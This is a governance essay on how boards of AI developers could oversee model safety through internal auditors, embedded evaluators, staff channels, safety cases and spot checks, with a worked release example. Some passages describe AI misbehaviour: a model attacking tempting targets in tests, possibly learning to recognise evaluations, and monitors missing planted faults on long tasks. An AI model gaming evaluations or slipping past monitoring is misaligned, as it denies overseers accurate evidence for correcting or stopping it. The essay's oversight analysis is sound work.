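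The wording could also let a company pass an audit with controls that cover too little. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". OpenAI's monitoring software could have passed such an audit before the attack on Hugging Face, even though it did not cover the hacking tests. Directors would need an auditor who also assesses whether the intended controls are adequate.

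The accord may still have some legal effect. According to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, the court in the Boeing case treated the board's public claims about precautions that Boeing was not taking as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Stockholders might make the same argument about a company that signed the accord but never set up the committee.

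The text does not rule out later legislation. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force, announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by early February 2027.

Nvidia set up a board committee in November to oversee export controls and national security. Its three directors will meet at least quarterly, hear directly from two internal teams and hire outside experts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Sets Up Board Committee To Oversee National Security, Chip Export Controls*. The arrangement resembles the accord's fourth layer, but the committee does not oversee model safety.

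### Internal auditors who report to the board

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that directors need their own source of information inside the company. Internal auditors are employees but independent of senior management, and they report to the board. They check whether the company's way of managing risk works, and do not run the safety tests themselves.

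An internal auditor at OpenAI with persistence and access could have found that gap by comparing a list of every place where powerful models were running with a list of every place that had the monitoring software.

The European code gives AI companies a reason to create an internal audit team, which Schuett proposed in 2023. Public documents do not show which developers have internal auditors who examine model safety and report to directors. Mid Staffordshire, the closest hospital example, is discouraging because doctors there were supposed to audit their own work and the system was ineffective. No trial seems to have tested whether internal audit makes hospitals safer.

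Schuett warns that management can capture the auditors and that their value depends on how well they spot weak practices. They can also audit the wrong areas. Boeing's corporate audit group planned its work each year around the company's biggest risks, but according to the stockholders it concentrated on production and finance. A board could guard against this by choosing at least one audit a year without consulting the executives.

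### Outside evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company for months, read logs, talk to staff and follow a model through training. This would help with evaluation awareness, because the evaluator could study what the model does in ordinary work as well as in tests it may recognise.

The closest arrangements so far are Anthropic's planned access for outside evaluators and OpenAI's November agreement with four outside organisations. It is too early to judge either by its evaluators' findings.

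In hospitals, Keogh's teams found understaffed wards by visiting at night, but the outside review at Morecambe Bay did little good because few people saw it. Access likewise lets evaluators at AI companies find problems, but the board benefits only if it receives their reports. The committee should get the evaluators' draft on the same day the managers do.

Evaluators who stay at a company for a long time may come to share its staff's sense of what is normal. Some will also hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators would help, though each new one would need weeks to learn the systems. Their pay is also a problem, because the European code defines an independent outsider as someone with no financial dependence on the company, and an evaluator who relies on its fees might not qualify.

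### Direct channels from staff to directors

A direct channel lets employees report safety concerns to a director or someone who works for the board. Boeing's employees could report them only to a body run by middle managers. SB 53 has made some features of a direct channel compulsory for large AI developers. OpenAI had already announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, among its changes after the dispute over Altman's dismissal.

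Chester is the closest hospital case because the consultants did reach the board, though only in front of the executives who had doubted them. Staff access to a board is only partly direct when their managers are in the room. The directors could have met the consultants alone first.

Managers at Mid Staffordshire reduced complaints to broad themes, and the same could easily happen to staff concerns in the quarterly report to directors that SB 53 requires. If directors learn only that staff made 14 reports and the company closed 12, they can't tell whether it closed them well. Directors could read a few of the original reports, with names removed, and ask the people who made them whether the company's account of the outcome is right. They also need to know what later happens to people who speak up.

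### Safety cases with an appointed critic

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "customers can use this model without a serious risk of large-scale cyberattacks". Its writers break this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. They might argue that the model is incapable of such attacks, that it would refuse to carry them out, or that monitoring would stop it in time. If only the third claim has good evidence, the reader can see that the whole case depends on monitoring.

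An appointed critic then writes the best case against release. The critic needs time, access to the same data and a guaranteed place on the agenda, because a volunteer who objects at the end of a meeting may just seem difficult.

Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for safety case reviews when a model reaches certain danger levels. Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose, and METR's criticism of the February 2026 report shows what a critic can contribute. But METR published that criticism in May, and criticism is more useful to a board before the board makes its decision.

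In *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, Liberati and colleagues evaluated safety cases that some NHS teams had written for the care of particular groups of patients. They found that writing them exposed some hidden hazards but took scarce skill and time. Senior leaders then had to choose between dealing with predicted dangers and those that had already hurt patients.

A British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Criticism can also become a formality if the same person makes the same mild objections every time and never delays a release. The board could record which objections changed something.

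### Unscheduled checks by directors

The trials of walk-rounds give little reason to send directors on tours, and the directors evidently did not learn about the software when they toured a Boeing factory in June 2018. In an AI company, a director would do better to choose a piece of work at short notice and examine it. For example, the director could choose ten severe alerts that staff closed last month, read the logs with an independent engineer and talk to the staff who closed the alerts.

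If staff wrongly closed 20% of the alerts, a random sample of ten has about an 89% chance of containing at least one mistake. If they wrongly closed 5%, the chance falls to 40%, and the director would have to sample about 30 alerts to raise it to 79%.

No AI company seems to have publicly committed its directors to checks like these. The closest evidence from hospitals again comes from Keogh's unannounced visits and from the chair of a highly rated NHS organisation who visited wards without warning. Neither example shows that the visits themselves improved care. The checks would lose much of their value if directors always chose the same week of the quarter, or if an assistant to the chief executive picked the alerts. If directors had a target number of checks, they could meet it by choosing easy ones.

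### A board meeting about a model release

The company, the model and the figures in this example are invented. A company wants to release a coding agent that can work alone for up to two days. Its board safety committee meets a week before the planned date. Three months earlier, before anyone had results, the committee agreed with the executives which findings would stop the release.

| Question | Evidence requested | Finding that would stop the release |
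|---|---|---|
| Where will the model run without monitoring? | A list of all planned uses, checked by the internal auditor | Any high-risk use without monitoring |
| How often does the monitoring miss serious misbehaviour? | The catch rate for planted faults, for each planned use | A catch rate below 80% in any planned use |
| How did the model do the first time it took each test? | Every result in order, and a list of the tests developers used in training | A failure that reappears in a new test |
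| Who thinks the model is not ready? | Unedited papers from the critic and the outside evaluator, and any reports from staff | A plausible route to serious harm that the safety case does not answer |
| How quickly can the company withdraw the model? | A timed rehearsal | Withdrawal takes more than an hour |

The directors first spend half an hour alone with the internal auditor and the outside evaluator. The auditor has found no unmonitored uses, and staff withdrew the model in 25 minutes during the rehearsal. The executives then join the meeting.

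The board hears that the model attacked none of the tempting targets in its latest alignment test. A director asks about the first attempt, when the model attacked them in 8% of runs. The developers had since retrained the model on similar examples, so the perfect score may mean that it learned to recognise the test. The evaluator therefore ran a new test that the developers had never seen, and the model attacked nothing in 300 runs.

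The absence of attacks in 300 runs is good news, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If customers gave the agent 100,000 tasks a day with a similar temptation, that rate would mean about 1,000 attacks a day. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the monitoring.

Here the executives report that the monitor caught 174 of 200 planted faults, or 87%, comfortably above the limit. The critic's paper contains the same result divided by the length of the task:

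| Length of task | Planted faults | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two hours | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Two hours to two days | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 174 | 87% |

Forty faults is a small sample, but the true catch rate for long tasks is probably between 40% and 70%, so chance does not explain the shortfall. The shortfall also affects two-day tasks, which are the main reason customers want the model, so this finding stops the release.

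The chief executive objects that a competitor will release a similar agent next week, and offers a plan to improve the monitoring within a month. The directors at Mid Staffordshire and Chester treated plans like this as if they were solutions. This committee replies that it will look at the new catch rate once it has been measured. In the meantime, it would consider a version restricted to tasks under two hours, provided the evaluator first tries to get around the restriction. The secretary records the vote, the chief executive's objection and the critic's figures in the minutes.

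A court would probably have been satisfied even if the committee had accepted the 87% and done nothing more, because the committee would still have had a reporting system, a regular meeting and minutes showing that it had discussed safety.

### Cost, expertise, leaks and false alarms

These practices are demanding, mostly because they take time from the few people who understand the models. The European code allows smaller companies to give the oversight role to a single director. Large developers can do more, but they already report to several authorities in different formats, and another layer could create the kind of "priority thicket" that kept NHS boards busy without informing them. A board could start with one practice and drop an existing report to make room for it. Nobody has measured how much harm any of the five practices prevents at an AI company, so claims that they are worth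 the effort are guesses.

Directors may also lack the knowledge to use the information they receive. In a 2025 survey by the accountancy firm EY, cited on CLS Blue Sky Blog, two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about AI. The survey covered companies in general, and boards of AI developers presumably know more. The questions in the example are fairly simple, but the answers are harder to judge. A director without technical training could ask for the catch rate and still not know whether the planted faults resembled real ones. The board can hire an adviser who answers only to it. But expertise alone is not enough, as the overconfident chairs of English hospital boards showed.

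The objection about leaks is stronger than boards' critics usually admit. Every evaluator with access to a dangerous model is another person someone could bribe or steal a laptop from. Companies can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on company premises and machines, and by giving directors the findings without the technical details of an attack. But executives can use secrecy as an excuse, so the board should decide for itself what an evaluator may not see.

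Lawyers may also fear that a critic's paper will turn up in a lawsuit, and a written warning that the board ignored would be damaging. But having few written records did not help Boeing's directors, because the judge counted the gaps against them.

False alarms are unavoidable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two of every 20 planned releases are unsafe, and that the board's checks stop 80% of unsafe releases and 15% of safe ones. On average, the board would stop 1.6 unsafe releases and 2.7 safe ones, so about 63% of its stops would be mistakes. The checks would still be worthwhile if an unsafe release did more than about 1.7 times as much damage as an unnecessary delay (2.7 ÷ 1.6), before counting the cost of the checks.

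The larger danger is that people stop taking the alarms seriously. After three unnecessary delays, staff may choose easier tests or argue for lower limits. A quick second check would shorten the mistaken delays. The committee could also review every stop some months later. It should review the releases it allowed as well, because a committee that examined only its false alarms would gradually learn to stop fewer releases.
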